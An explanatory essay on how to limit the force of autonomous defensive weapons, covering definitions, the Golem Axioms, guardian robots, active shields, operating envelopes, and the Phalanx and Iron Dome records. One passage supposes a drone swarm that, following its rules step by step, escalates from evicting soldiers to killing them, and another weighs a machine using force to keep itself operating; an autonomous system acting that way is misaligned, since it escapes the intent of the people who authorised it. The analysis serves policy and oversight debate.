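# Design limits that keep an autonomous defensive system's force proportional and defensive

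## What is an autonomous defensive system, and what does it mean to limit its force by design?

A defensive autonomous system is a machine that uses force without a human choosing each target, and that its owners intend to use only to stop attacks on what it protects. The usual example is a missile interceptor, which combines a radar, a computer and a gun or launcher to guard a ship or military base. Once people switch it on, the radar tracks objects in the sky, the computer compares each track with criteria that people set beforehand, and the weapon fires when a track matches. An engagement is one use of force against one target, and an interceptor may have to carry out several in quick succession. Armed forces have had such machines for decades. Software that automatically cuts an intruder off from a computer network is also a defensive autonomous system, although it uses no physical force.

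Limiting an autonomous defensive system's force by design means deciding in advance how it will judge whether an attack is happening and how much force would stop it, which a soldier or police officer would otherwise judge on the spot. This is difficult mainly because people must make these decisions for situations they have not seen, and the difficulty already shows in the definitions.

### Autonomy and the human operator

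An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. This definition closely follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this kind. The directive may change, since the White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this definition the standard view and object that it is too broad, since it includes landmines, interceptors and arguably trained combat dogs. Their own base definition adds that the weapon must be machine-based and that a broken one still counts. The standard definition's breadth does no harm in a discussion of interceptors.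 The directive's exclusion of cyberspace capabilities matters more, because it means the directive does not cover automatic network defence, where "force" means something like disabling or disconnecting a computer.

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether a person or the machine selects the individual target. If an officer sets an interceptor to shoot down anti-ship missiles, the officer has chosen a class of target and the machine picks the particular missile, so the system is autonomous. If the weapon could engage only a particular flight of aircraft that the officer had pointed out on the screen, the Department of Defense would class it as semi-autonomous. The chair of the UN expert group on these weapons made the same distinction in a United Nations transcript from September 2026, saying that a weapon is still autonomous if people specify only a category of targets and the weapon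 finds the individual ones itself.

Discussions of human involvement usually refer to a loop. With a human in the loop, the interceptor finds the incoming missile, then waits for someone to approve the shot. With a human on the loop, the system doesn't wait for approval, but a person watches it and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" with its category of operator-supervised ones.

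These categories depend on how much time the operator has, as well as on the machine. The Pentagon defines an operator-supervised system as one whose operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the operator may not have time to do so. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, lists Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun among fully autonomous weapons, which Kleczkowska says operators cannot correct quickly enough when they fail. With the same operator and stop button, a Phalanx could have a human on the loop against a slow drone but effectively none against a supersonic missile.

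A commentary in War on the Rocks objects to the whole picture. Talk of loops suggests a continuous oversight that even ordinary weapons do not have, when the human judgement that counts comes earlier, as people authorise force before deploying the weapon. There is something to this, and it bears on where to put limits. But watching a machine that acts first may soon be a more common job than it is now. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI does so under human monitoring, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. (The Pentagon's reply was that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.)

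### Four meanings of "defensive"

Nothing so far settles what makes a system defensive, and the UN group chose to leave the matter out. After thirty days of formal meetings over three years, by the chair's count in another United Nations transcript, the group characterised lethal autonomous weapons by what a system is capable of doing. It considered but did not adopt proposals to use the purpose of the design or the system's primary function instead. A missile interceptor may well therefore fall inside the category, even if its purpose is protective. Lundgren and Wood note that debris from a target can fall on an inhabited area, which is enough to make a weapon capable of causing loss of life. The text's legal force is still undecided. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states gave experts two years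 to develop an instrument without deciding whether it should be binding.

A weapon labelled defensive still gets easier treatment. The American directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, according to the commentary in War on the Rocks. A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense waives this review for some operator-supervised systems that engage only materiel (objects, not people). One such group is used for local defence of bases and crewed vehicles, where it intercepts attacks that leave very little time to respond or that send many weapons at once. The meaning of the label therefore matters. "Defensive" can mean at least four things, and a weapon can be defensive in one sense but not another.

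A system's hardware might make it defensive. An interceptor on a concrete base cannot move, and Lundgren and Wood treat mobility as a core capability of offensive systems, while a fixed weapon will often be defending the spot it stands on. They also think offensive and defensive weapons are hard to separate cleanly, because so much depends on how they are used. A ship can carry its deck gun into an invasion, and a long-range launcher can shoot down aircraft over a neighbouring country without moving.

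Whether a system is defensive might instead depend on its orders. Kleczkowska takes roughly this view, arguing that whether a weapon's autonomous functions serve defence or offence depends on the task and on how people apply them. The American waiver also depends on intended use. But orders can change faster than the weapon does. Lundgren and Wood imagine overseers switching missile-armed drones from reconnaissance to strike mode in mid-flight after the drones find enemy positions. Orders can also limit a weapon to much less than it is capable of. Altius drones, made by the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly run a whole mission by themselves, but an operator still has to make the final decision on whether to engage, according to Just Security.

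Limiting what an autonomous system can target does not always make it defensive. An interceptor that can target only missiles and shells in flight seems defensive almost by construction, but longer target lists quickly lose this quality. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to what lawyers call military objectives by nature. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives missiles, tanks, military radars and warships as examples. Such objects are unlikely to turn out to be civilian at the moment of the strike, but the rule applies regardless of who started the fight. Even a tank parked in its own barracks is on the list. Israel's Harpy, a drone that has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s, has about as narrow a target list as any weapon could have, yet many of those radars are part of a country's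 air defence.

The sense of "defensive" that matters most is how the system actually behaves. An interceptor with short-range hardware, faultless orders and a target list containing only missiles may still fire at a friendly aircraft that its computer has misidentified. The Department of Defense counts coding errors, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, and an enemy can use the last three to cause such a mistake deliberately. Unlike with the hardware, orders and target list, nobody can simply look up the system's behaviour before switching it on.

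### Why "act only in defence" is hard to specify

The obvious instruction, "act only in defence", works tolerably well against a missile already on its way to a base, because radar can measure most of the facts that make firing defensive, such as the missile's position, its speed and where its path ends. The instruction is harder to apply when the same system guards a town and an armed drone stops two kilometres outside and stays there. Radar can measure the drone's size and show that it isn't moving, and a camera might show that it carries a munition, but neither can detect whether anyone intends to use it.

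An engineer still has to pick a rule. Under "Fire at any armed drone within three kilometres", the system may destroy a drone that was only watching, or was guarding people on the other side, in which case the town's machine has attacked first. "Fire only after it releases its munition" avoids that problem but may be useless, since shooting the drone doesn't stop a bomb that is already falling. The town could announce a boundary and fire at whatever crosses it. This gives fair warning, but it detects trespassing, which may not be an attack. An opponent can hover one metre behind the line for a week, or send cheap unarmed drones across it until the town runs out of ammunition. Each rule replaces the question of whether there is an attack with something a sensor can measure, and how poor a substitute that is depends on the place and on who is operating nearby.

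Law and moral philosophy have names for these questions. Necessity requires that no milder means would stop the attack; jamming the drone's radio link might be enough. Under human rights law on policing, according to the ICRC, force may be used only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Defensive proportionality limits how much force a defender may use to stop an attack. Collateral proportionality, a separate test from the law of war, requires that the expected civilian harm, say from wreckage landing on a farmhouse, not be excessive compared with the military advantage expected from bringing the drone down. Imminence requires that an attack is about to happen and leaves no time for other means, which is unclear when a drone just hovers.

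Defence of others is the use of force to protect someone other than the one using it. This is a special case for a person but the normal one for a machine, and someone has to specify whom the machine protects. They must decide, for example, whether it should protect the next village if the drone turns that way, or a patrol vehicle with nobody in it. The American waiver covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, so at least one government does not limit protection to people.

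### Where a limit can sit

A designer who cannot program "defence" as such can still restrict what the system may target, how much force it may use, when it may use it, and under whose supervision. Each restriction can be imposed through the conditions under which people switch the system on, rules in its software, or requirements on its outward behaviour. For example, to keep an interceptor from shooting at airliners, the crew could switch it on only while the airspace is closed to civil traffic. Programmers could make the software block any shot at a track that broadcasts a civil identification code. Or the buyer could require that the system never fire on an airliner in trials with mixed traffic, and let the manufacturer decide how to achieve that.

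The conditions of activation matter a lot for autonomous weapons because, as *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) explains, the surroundings trigger the weapon. The person who activates it therefore does not know the specific target, or when and where the force will fall. That person can know the operating envelope, which is the target types, area, time and number of engagements that people fix before activation. The paper adds control over the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out for the duration, and supervision while the system runs. If civilian aircraft are kept out, an interceptor need not be able to tell an airliner from a bomber. Some governments would like to rely heavily on advance permission. Turkey put on record in the UN group that it reads the agreed text as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection, within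 mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. The weakness is that people set the envelope for a whole period, and civilian aircraft may enter the area during that time.

Software rules apply to each engagement separately. Kleczkowska describes a weapon with a library of targets that may fire only when its sensors find a match, and so prefers to say that it "detects" targets rather than "selects" them. A runtime filter is a more general software component that checks each proposed action against rules and blocks any that break them. These rules still apply when the operator is tired. But they can use only what the system can measure or infer, which may be unreliable if, for example, an airliner's transponder is broken, and they cover only the situations someone anticipated. Kleczkowska sees no legal ground for excluding autonomous weapons from self-defence in advance, but warns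 that their use may breach necessity and proportionality because designers cannot foresee all the conditions in which the weapons will operate.

Engineers can meet a requirement on a system's outward behaviour with any mechanism that produces that behaviour. For example, the Department of Defense requires a system to complete its engagements within the period and area its commanders intend or, if it cannot, to break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. A simple timer and a map might satisfy this, and so might a neural network trained until it behaves as required. This kind of requirement is therefore useful when the software contains no readable rule to inspect. However, somebody has to show that the behaviour holds in realistic conditions and against adversaries who adapt. The requirement also has to demand some action, because an interceptor that never fires would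 comply with every prohibition without protecting anyone. The Department of Defense accordingly notes that minimising failures does not mean getting the risk as low as possible by never engaging a target.

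## What rules have been proposed for a machine that may only defend?

Gould and Hamilton (2024) draw nine rules for a defensive machine from a Jewish folk tale in *Defensive Autonomous Weapon Systems, Humanitarian Intervention, and the Golem of Prague*. The rules consist almost entirely of requirements on the machine's outward behaviour. The paper is still a preprint, and Gould says in *Math Papers* that it is looking for a journal.

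A golem is an artificial man whom a rabbi makes from clay and brings to life. Gould and Hamilton use a version of the story that Rabbi Yehudah Yudl Rosenberg of Warsaw published in 1909. In it, a golem called Yossele guards the Jews of Prague against people who try to frame them for murder. Yossele strikes only those who have struck first, never kills, and drags culprits to the authorities. Once the danger is over, his maker turns him back into clay. Golems in older tales often grow too strong, and some attack the people they live among. Gould and Hamilton take those tales to show that people must keep control of a defensive machine.

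The proposed modern golem would protect communities whose own state is unable or unwilling to protect them. A sponsor such as the UN or NATO might send it where no government wants to risk its troops. It could be a swarm of drones high above a street market, since it need not look like a man.

### The nine Golem Axioms

Gould and Hamilton call their rules the Golem Axioms.

| Axiom | What it rules out |
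|---|---|
| 1. Fully autonomous | A machine that people steer, or that needs their decisions in real time |
| 2. Able to learn and adapt | A fixed set of responses that fails in an unforeseen situation |
| 3. Open to new instructions | A machine that people cannot redirect or shut off |
| 4. Cannot be hacked | Anyone taking it over or altering it so that it breaks the other axioms |
| 5. Free of bias | Mistakes about who is dangerous because of race, religion, dress or sex |
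| 6. Reliable discrimination | Attacks on the people it protects, on aid workers or on anyone else who is no threat |
| 7. Specified zone of use | Operating outside an area that people set in advance |
| 8. Not sentient | A machine whose own welfare could justify force |
| 9. Alignment with moral principles | Excessive force, torture, desecrating corpses, hurting civilians, breaking international law, abandoning a "defensive posture" |

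Except for the one about sentience, these axioms are requirements for the machine's abilities and behavior, not rules written into its software. Gould and Hamilton contrast them with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a runtime filter for weapons. They also set aside whether anyone could build such a machine or know that a given machine met the axioms.

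Assuming that the machine is predictable, unbiased and hard to hack sets aside some standard objections to autonomous weapons. This is reasonable in philosophy, because it isolates the question of whether anything would still be wrong with a defensive machine that worked, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to accept a real one.

The list also has no rule for conflicts between axioms. Gould and Hamilton hold that each axiom is necessary and none takes priority, so it is unclear, for example, what the machine should do if the people entitled to give it new instructions order an attack. They relax the standard a little by allowing that a machine that met only some axioms, or weaker versions of them, would still count as defensive. Even a machine that met all nine might be wrong to use, for instance if the community it protects had not agreed to it.

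### Five cases

A soldier under fire may shoot back in self-defence, but the machine has no welfare to defend, so Gould and Hamilton conclude that any force it uses must be in defence of others. They apply this to five cases, most of which assume one side's fighters are just and the other's unjust.

In the case Gould and Hamilton call Humans, the machine may use force, including lethal force, against unjust fighters who pose an imminent threat to people, for example by bombing a city indiscriminately. They reason that if it may not use force here, it is unclear that it ever may. But the people it may protect include the just side's soldiers in their bases, so the machine takes part in the war as well as sheltering civilians from it.

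In System, attackers fire rockets at the machine, and a hit would leave it unable to protect anyone. The machine should take cover if it can. It may kill the attackers only if it has no other way to survive and its loss would leave people exposed to them.

This rule is sensible, but it relaxes the usual requirement that a threat be imminent, because the attackers may not be in a position to threaten anyone until the machine is gone. It also gives more licence to a machine with no backup. If a town has only one interceptor, almost any serious attack on it counts as an attack on the town, whereas the people of a town with three may still be safe after losing one.

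In Component, a similar attack on a smaller scale, someone shoots at one drone from a swarm that can spare it. The machine may not use force merely to save the drone. If losing parts would reduce the swarm's ability to protect people, it may use proportional force, and Gould and Hamilton suggest means such as rubber bullets, tasers and stun grenades. An opponent could exploit this rule by taking drones one at a time. Each is expendable while two hundred remain, but the swarm has to start defending itself at some point before the last one is lost, and the paper gives no method for deciding when.

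The latent case is the hardest of the five. Hostile forces have settled near a vulnerable population and are not attacking but could at any time, like an armed drone hovering outside a town. Gould and Hamilton think watching and waiting is not enough, because the machine has a limited number of components, and an enemy could scatter its forces until the machine could no longer protect anyone. They conclude that the machine may drive the forces away by non-lethal means.

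That is a mild form of pre-emption, since the machine uses force before anyone has launched an attack. Yossele waited until someone hit him, so he would not have done it. The argument from scarcity is also awkward, because it makes the case for using force on these soldiers depend partly on how many drones the sponsor bought.

There is also a risk of escalation, which Gould and Hamilton do not discuss. If the swarm uses stun grenades on the armed soldiers, some will probably shoot at it. The rule from Component then permits more non-lethal force. If losses threaten the whole swarm, and it cannot withdraw without exposing the population, the rule from System permits it to kill. The swarm would have followed the rules at every step, even though it used force first. A designer could prevent this by making the swarm retreat from any fight started by its own attempt to evict the soldiers, but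 then the soldiers could resist eviction by shooting.

In Vengeance, the protected community wins and then tries to punish its former attackers. The machine may keep guarding the community against real threats but may not directly help with the new offensive, whatever the motive. The rule is clear when an action is plainly defensive or plainly offensive, but many wars have a long period between the two, in which the winning side crosses a border to destroy the launchers that have been shelling it, and then stays. The rule works only if someone can tell when such an operation stopped being defensive.

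### Does such a machine help defenders more than aggressors?

Gould and Hamilton claim that a machine bound by the axioms is more useful to a defender than to an aggressor, and they call the difference the Offensive/Defensive Utility Gap. If a persecuting group and its victims each own one, the victims' machine can work to stop the persecution, with lethal force if necessary. The persecutors' machine cannot join in the persecution, and may act only if the victims go beyond what a defensive war allows.

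Part of this is true by definition, because a machine that helped to persecute people would break the axioms. The rest depends on how well the machine can assess the whole war. An ordinary interceptor fires at any incoming shell. If persecutors put one beside the guns they are using to bombard a town, it will shoot down the shells that the town's defenders fire back, just as well as an identical interceptor inside the town would shoot down the persecutors' shells. The design gives neither side an advantage. To give the town one, the persecutors' machine would have to recognise that the shells coming towards it were justified and let them land, and few armies seem likely to buy a machine that did this.

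Gould and Hamilton raise two objections of their own. One is that military resources are interchangeable. If a machine guards the villages, the soldiers who used to guard them are free to attack someone. A community fighting for survival might then fight for revenge, and an aggressor with such a machine would gain spare soldiers too. Gould and Hamilton reply that money, food and medical supplies also free resources for fighting, so anyone who rejects the machine on this ground must reject humanitarian aid as well.

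The reply works against the conclusion that it is wrong to give anyone the machine, but it does not show that the defender keeps its advantage. Suppose an aggressor has 10,000 soldiers and keeps 4,000 at home to guard its towns. If a machine takes over guard duty, the aggressor can send 10,000 soldiers to the front instead of 6,000, even if the machine never fires outside those towns. Food aid would also free some resources, but it would not replace a garrison. Gould and Hamilton accept that the objection shows a limit to the defender's advantage but deny that it eliminates the advantage. Whether they are right depends on numbers they do not supply. The objection matters much less if an outside sponsor gives machines only to the threatened side, which is the arrangement they mostly have in mind.

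The other objection is that a state could keep moving the border the machine protects. It could capture land with ordinary troops, move civilians in, and bring up the machine to protect them. Each engagement would defend civilians, but together the engagements would hold conquered territory. Gould and Hamilton answer that a state can use ordinary troops the same way. They add that a sponsor could limit the machine to a zone fixed in advance, and could redraw that zone to stop the encroachment.

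Fixing the zone would help as long as the sponsor controls the machine. A state that builds its own machine will draw its own zone, presumably around the settlers. The members of the sponsoring body also have to agree with one another. Gould and Hamilton describe how disagreement between the United States and Russia kept the UN Security Council from agreeing on an approach to the Syrian civil war, and the same governments could easily disagree about a contested border. Still, a fixed zone has one large advantage, because the machine can apply it using only its own location, without having to identify conquest.

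Roff (2015) raises a more basic objection in *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality*. Roff argues that even the clearest case of a defensive war against an unjust aggressor would be impermissible if the defender used autonomous weapons, because using them would make a peaceful settlement harder. This kind of proportionality applies to the decision to go to war, not to each shot, so a machine could follow the axioms in every engagement and the war could still be disproportionate.

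Gould and Hamilton come closest to addressing Roff's worry about ending wars when they consider the objection that cheap machines make wars easier to start. They reply that cheap machines also make rescues easier to start, and that in a case like Rwanda in 1994 the practical choice might be between sending machines and letting the killing continue. This answers the worry about starting wars better than it answers Roff's. But Roff's argument seems stronger against machines that kill soldiers than against machines that shoot down rockets, because the other side has less to forgive when it loses only rockets.

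### Aiming only at weapons

A narrower proposal would have the machine target only offensive weapons, never people. In *A Defense for Guardian Robots*, Anugrah (2024) suggests calling such autonomous weapons "guardian robots" and wants states to regulate them separately from lethal ones. Anugrah's model is Iron Dome, which can prioritize rockets heading for populated areas and fires two interceptors at each rocket. Anugrah cites a claimed success rate of 97 percent and reports that almost all the failures have been rockets that got through.

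Anugrah wants an international agreement that defines defense-only weapons and sets a "tit for tat" limit, under which the response must match the scale of the attack. The agreement would leave out the "means-end" standard, which judges force by whether it stops the attacker from attacking again. A timer could also delay the machine's response so that a person could override it. Anugrah would add a self-destruct feature and custom-built hardware to keep an enemy from reusing a captured machine.

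Targeting only objects avoids some very hard judgements. An interceptor does not have to determine whether an armed man is a surrendering soldier or a civilian who carries a weapon for protection, which Anugrah considered beyond the AI of the time. A rocket in flight has nobody on board, and the attack has plainly begun. Gould and Hamilton's machine has neither advantage when it faces soldiers on the ground.

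However, most of the benefit comes from the rocket being uncrewed and already in flight. "Offensive weapons" also include bombers, tanks and loaded launchers. A machine that destroys a bomber in flight will probably kill the crew, even if it aims only at the aircraft. A launcher in a field may have nobody near it, but the machine would have to judge whether the launcher was about to fire. A machine can do little to a rifle without endangering the person holding it. To avoid these judgements, the rule would have to allow attacks only on something like uncrewed munitions already in flight. That would suit Iron Dome but would leave a village unprotected from most of the people who might attack it.

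Even then, some judgements about people remain. Debris from an interception can land on someone, and an interceptor destroys a rocket whether or not the people who launched it were defending themselves. It can also misidentify an object. Anugrah concedes that an enemy could feed the system false positives and trick it into treating "human baits" as weapons, making a guardian robot lethal. The proposed remedies are close human oversight and the timer, which return the hard judgement to a person who may have to make it in a hurry. Anugrah also argues that such weapons are dangerous only in extreme malfunctions, but the evidence for this is the record of one short-range system.

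The tit-for-tat limit does not suit interception well. Firing two interceptors at one rocket is not an equal exchange, but nobody objects because interceptors are not meant to hurt anyone. The limit makes more sense for return fire, though a defender could fire back one rocket for each one received without protecting anybody. Gould and Hamilton instead measure force by what the situation demands, which seems closer to the standard that Anugrah wants to exclude.

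### What a "defensive posture" would have to mean

Anugrah's machine can have fairly simple rules because it does so little. Gould and Hamilton's machine has to do much more, and most of the difficulty lies in their ninth axiom, on moral principles. Only that axiom, which includes a defensive posture, clearly forbids using the machine for an invasion. If a machine satisfied only the other eight, an army could draw its zone around a neighbouring country and order it to destroy the forces there, and the machine would carry out the invasion while telling soldiers from aid workers without error.

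The same axiom produces the answer in Vengeance and the claimed advantage to defenders, and it contains the limit on excessive force, yet it gets only one paragraph. Some of its rules are clear enough, such as the ban on torture, but others conflict. The machine must follow international law, and it must not hurt civilians. But the law's test of collateral proportionality allows some expected civilian harm, so an interceptor whose debris might hit a farmhouse could satisfy the law and still break the axiom.

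The law of war also binds both sides equally, whoever started the fight, whereas Gould and Hamilton's cases depend on which side is just. A machine that applied the law of war perfectly would still not detect that the community it protects had begun a war of revenge. To detect that, it would need the separate law on when states may use force at all, and enough facts about the war to apply it.

Gould and Hamilton say in a note that the line between offence and defence is often clear in the abstract but messy in practice, and suggest that bodies such as the UN could draw it in real situations. Lundgren and Wood share this doubt but still find the two words useful as rules of thumb for debate. The UN may be the right body to decide, but it would have to write the detailed rules that the axiom lacks in advance, because no committee can meet between a rocket's launch and its arrival.

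The axiom also requires the protected community, the developer, the donor and the commander to align their values. In the tale, the rabbi filled all these roles. In a case like Latent, the villagers might want the soldiers gone tonight while the donor fears a wider war, and the axiom does not settle whose view the machine should follow.

An older proposal avoids much of this by relying far less on the machine's understanding. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) described "active shields", automated systems that protect without threatening anyone. His example is a space-based defence that would fire only at massive flights of missiles, such as a thousand launched at once, so nobody could use it to attack or to blockade space. Generals would have no day-to-day command of it, and other countries could inspect its key designs and components. Drexler thought it would be even better if the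 shield could not tell one attacking side from another, so that it would also stop its own builders' missiles.

Drexler's shield reverses two of the Golem Axioms. Gould and Hamilton want a machine that tells friend from foe and accepts new instructions at any time. Drexler's shield would be trustworthy largely because it would do neither. No general could order it to attack, and it would not have to judge whose cause was just. But it would protect against very little. An attacker could stay below the threshold by launching a few missiles at a time, and the shield would be useless against soldiers entering a village. It would also shoot down a massive retaliation as readily as a first strike.

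In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) return to active shields as a way for the United States to reassure rivals that it would not strike first with weapons derived from powerful AI. They stress that the condition for unlocking a shield is hard to write, because both sides have reasons to fool the logic that decides whether an attack has occurred. The shield's owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. Each side also has an incentive to negotiate for criteria that it privately knows how to fake.

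Patell and Guest therefore see promise in narrower rules, such as a geofence, which disables a weapon outside a permitted area. A geofenced weapon only has to establish where it is, whereas a ban on first strikes requires the machine to solve a complex classification problem. They expect such a rule to be easier to agree on and harder to cheat. But a geofence does not restrict what the weapon does inside the permitted area. The weapon could still attack people there who had not attacked anyone, so the rule would also need to define defence.

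## Which limits can people fix before the system is switched on?

A geofence is one part of a weapon's operating envelope, which also covers the types of target, the time and the number of engagements. An envelope usually also includes a firing status, which determines how the weapon treats unidentified objects, and some way for the weapon to switch itself off. A computer can check all of these by measuring or counting. Someone still has to judge whether an attack is likely and what else might be in the line of fire, but does so hours or days beforehand and turns the judgement into numbers.

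Suppose a warship has to pass a hostile coast. Its crew might allow the ship's gun to fire at no more than ten objects over the next six hours, and only at those that approach faster than 150 metres a second and come within two kilometres. The gun may fire only when all these conditions hold, so adding another can only shrink the set of things it may shoot at.

### The separate limits

The gun can identify a target type, such as anti-ship missiles, only by measurements of an object's speed, path, size or radio signal. A limit on target type therefore works only as well as the specified measurements match the targets people intended.

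"Area" can mean three places: where the weapon may be, where a target may be when the weapon fires, and where bullets and wreckage may come down. A geofence usually covers only the first, though the third is often the largest. The American land version of the Phalanx gun fires shells that self-destruct in the air, because those that miss could otherwise land on houses. The naval version fires solid metal rounds, and its crew relies on the water being empty.

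A time limit is useful mainly because information goes out of date. If the crew knows the airspace is closed until noon, the gun's permission to fire should end at noon.

The cap on engagements limits the damage from mistakes nobody predicted. If each engagement had a one in a hundred chance of hitting the wrong thing, a cap of ten would keep the expected number of such mistakes at or below 0.1. The cap still works if that estimate is badly wrong. If a gun's software mistook every airliner for a missile, the gun could attack ten airliners, but then it would have to stop. However, an attacker can send more than ten missiles, so a defensive weapon's cap has to exceed the largest attack its owners expect, or else work as a checkpoint where a person renews the permission.

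Air defence crews commonly use three firing statuses. Under "weapons hold" they fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. An unidentified object, such as an airliner with a broken transponder, is therefore fairly safe under weapons tight but in serious danger under weapons free, even though the radar and software are the same.

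Automatic deactivation covers the case where nobody can switch the weapon off. The weapon can be set to shut down after a fixed time or when it loses contact with its crew. Shutting down on lost contact is risky for a defensive weapon, because an enemy can then disable it by jamming the radio link.

### One engagement by a ship's gun

The Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun that American warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. According to the US Navy's public descriptions, a single mount does the whole job, from searching for targets to checking whether it has destroyed them.

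A search radar sweeps the sky and picks up an object. A second radar follows it and measures its range, speed and direction. According to public accounts of the gun, the computer then checks whether the object is coming closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum that the crew can adjust. The gun does not check for the coded radio reply that friendly military aircraft use to identify themselves. If the object meets these criteria and the crew has set the gun to automatic, the gun opens fire at up to 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks both the bullets and the target, and the computer keeps correcting the aim to close the gap between them. When the radar shows that the object has broken up or is no longer a threat, the gun stops firing and goes back to searching.

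According to published estimates, the gun has an effective range of around 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds. The magazine holds about 1,550 rounds, enough for roughly 20 seconds of fire.

The gun's tests work without establishing that anybody is attacking, because very few innocent objects fly straight at a warship at several hundred metres a second. On the open sea, the tests are therefore a good substitute for detecting an attack, but they would be a poor one beside an airport. The tests are the same in both places, so much of the gun's safety comes from where the crew decides to switch it on.

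Two accidents show how literally the Phalanx gun applies its three published tests. In a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on the USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired again at the falling wreck because it still counted as a threat. Some bullets struck the bridge of another American ship, the USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. During the Gulf War in 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, the metallic strips that ships release to confuse missiles, launched by the battleship USS Missouri. A few rounds hit the Missouri, two or three miles away, but nobody was hurt. In both cases the bullets went well beyond the target, and the three tests take no account of what lies behind it.

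### Iron Dome's map

Iron Dome, which Israel has used since 2011 against short-range rockets, adds a test that the Phalanx lacks. Its radar follows a rocket shortly after launch, and its computer works out where the rocket will land and compares that point with a map of protected areas. If the rocket is going to fall in a field, the system lets it fall. (Published accounts differ on whether an operator approves each launch.)

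A defensive system can predict where an unguided rocket will land because, once the motor burns out, physics largely determines the rocket's path. Without air resistance, a rocket that leaves the ground at speed v and angle θ travels v² sin(2θ)/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Since the distance depends on the square of the speed, a 1 percent error in measuring the speed produces an error of about 2 percent in the distance, or 400 metres for a rocket with a range of 20 kilometres. Iron Dome can keep refining its estimate as the rocket flies, but its operators still need a margin around each town. A wide margin wastes interceptors on rockets that would have hit nothing, and a narrow one lets through some that will hit the town. The method doesn't work against drones or guided missiles, which can turn.

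Figures from November 2012 show how much difference the map makes. The Israeli military counted 1,506 rockets in eight days. Of these, 152 failed on launch, 875 fell on open ground, 58 hit built-up areas and Iron Dome intercepted 421. By that count, only about a third of the rockets needed intercepting, and the system stopped 88 percent of those. Later Israeli claims put the interception rate higher, including the 97 percent that Anugrah cites.

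The MIT physicist Theodore Postol disputed the early figures. He studied videos of the smoke trails and argued that an interceptor has to meet a rocket almost head-on to destroy its warhead, but most of those in the videos approached from the side or from behind. In 2014 he put the true rate at 5 percent or lower. Israeli officials and engineers rejected this, and 5 percent is hard to reconcile with how few people the rockets killed, although sirens and shelters also explain some of that. The high figures come from the system's owner, which has not released the data needed to check them. A success rate based only on attempted interceptions also leaves out rockets the system never tried to intercept because its computer wrongly predicted they would land in a field.

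The map comes closer to necessity than any other limit in this section, because the system uses no force against a rocket that would hurt nobody. The motive is at least partly to save interceptors, since each costs tens of thousands of dollars and a battery carries only several dozen. The people who draw the map also decide, in advance and in detail, whom the system protects. In July 2014 a rocket killed a man in a Bedouin community in the Negev desert that the Israeli state did not recognise as a village. Residents and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel complained that the authorities treated such places as open ground. A perfectly accurate computer would not have changed the outcome, because it would have followed the same map.

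### What the American directive leaves open

The American directive on autonomous weapons exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they engage only materiel in local defence against sudden or massed attacks. These conditions amount to a rough set of operating limits, which a Phalanx on a warship easily meets. But the directive gives no distance for "local" and no limit on time or the number of engagements, so commanders have to set those.

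The directive limits the targeting of people less strictly than the word "materiel" suggests. The 2012 edition let supervised weapons defend bases and ships but excluded "selecting humans as targets". The 2023 edition, which the White House has told the Pentagon to update, gets a similar result by limiting the exemption from senior review to weapons that target materiel. A crewed bomber counts as materiel, so a weapon may kill the people inside one and still be exempt. Neither edition bans weapons that select people. Developers must take such weapons through the senior review, which the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive in cases of urgent military need.

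### The limits that states discussed in Geneva

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) went further than the directive by trying to list the parts of an envelope. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), would have had states limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously. Under the draft, states should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and make sure that people can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself. The draft gave no figures, so a perimeter could be as small as a harbour or as large as a province.

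Under the draft, a weapon also should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning while it runs. An envelope needs this rule because a limit that the software can rewrite isn't fixed in advance. The rule seems to conflict with Gould and Hamilton's demand for a machine that learns and adapts, though the two are compatible if the machine may learn how to act within its limits but may not change them.

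The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, after a week in which several of these points came under pressure. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, records a debate about the phrase on the number of engagements, which was no longer in the chair's proposals. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it back. Norway accepted that a broader phrase, "scale of operation", already covered it, but thought the specific version more useful, because making a weapon stop for reauthorisation after a set number of engagements is a practical way to keep it in line with its commander's intent. The Human Rights Watch and Reuters reports on the final text don't mention whether the phrase returned.

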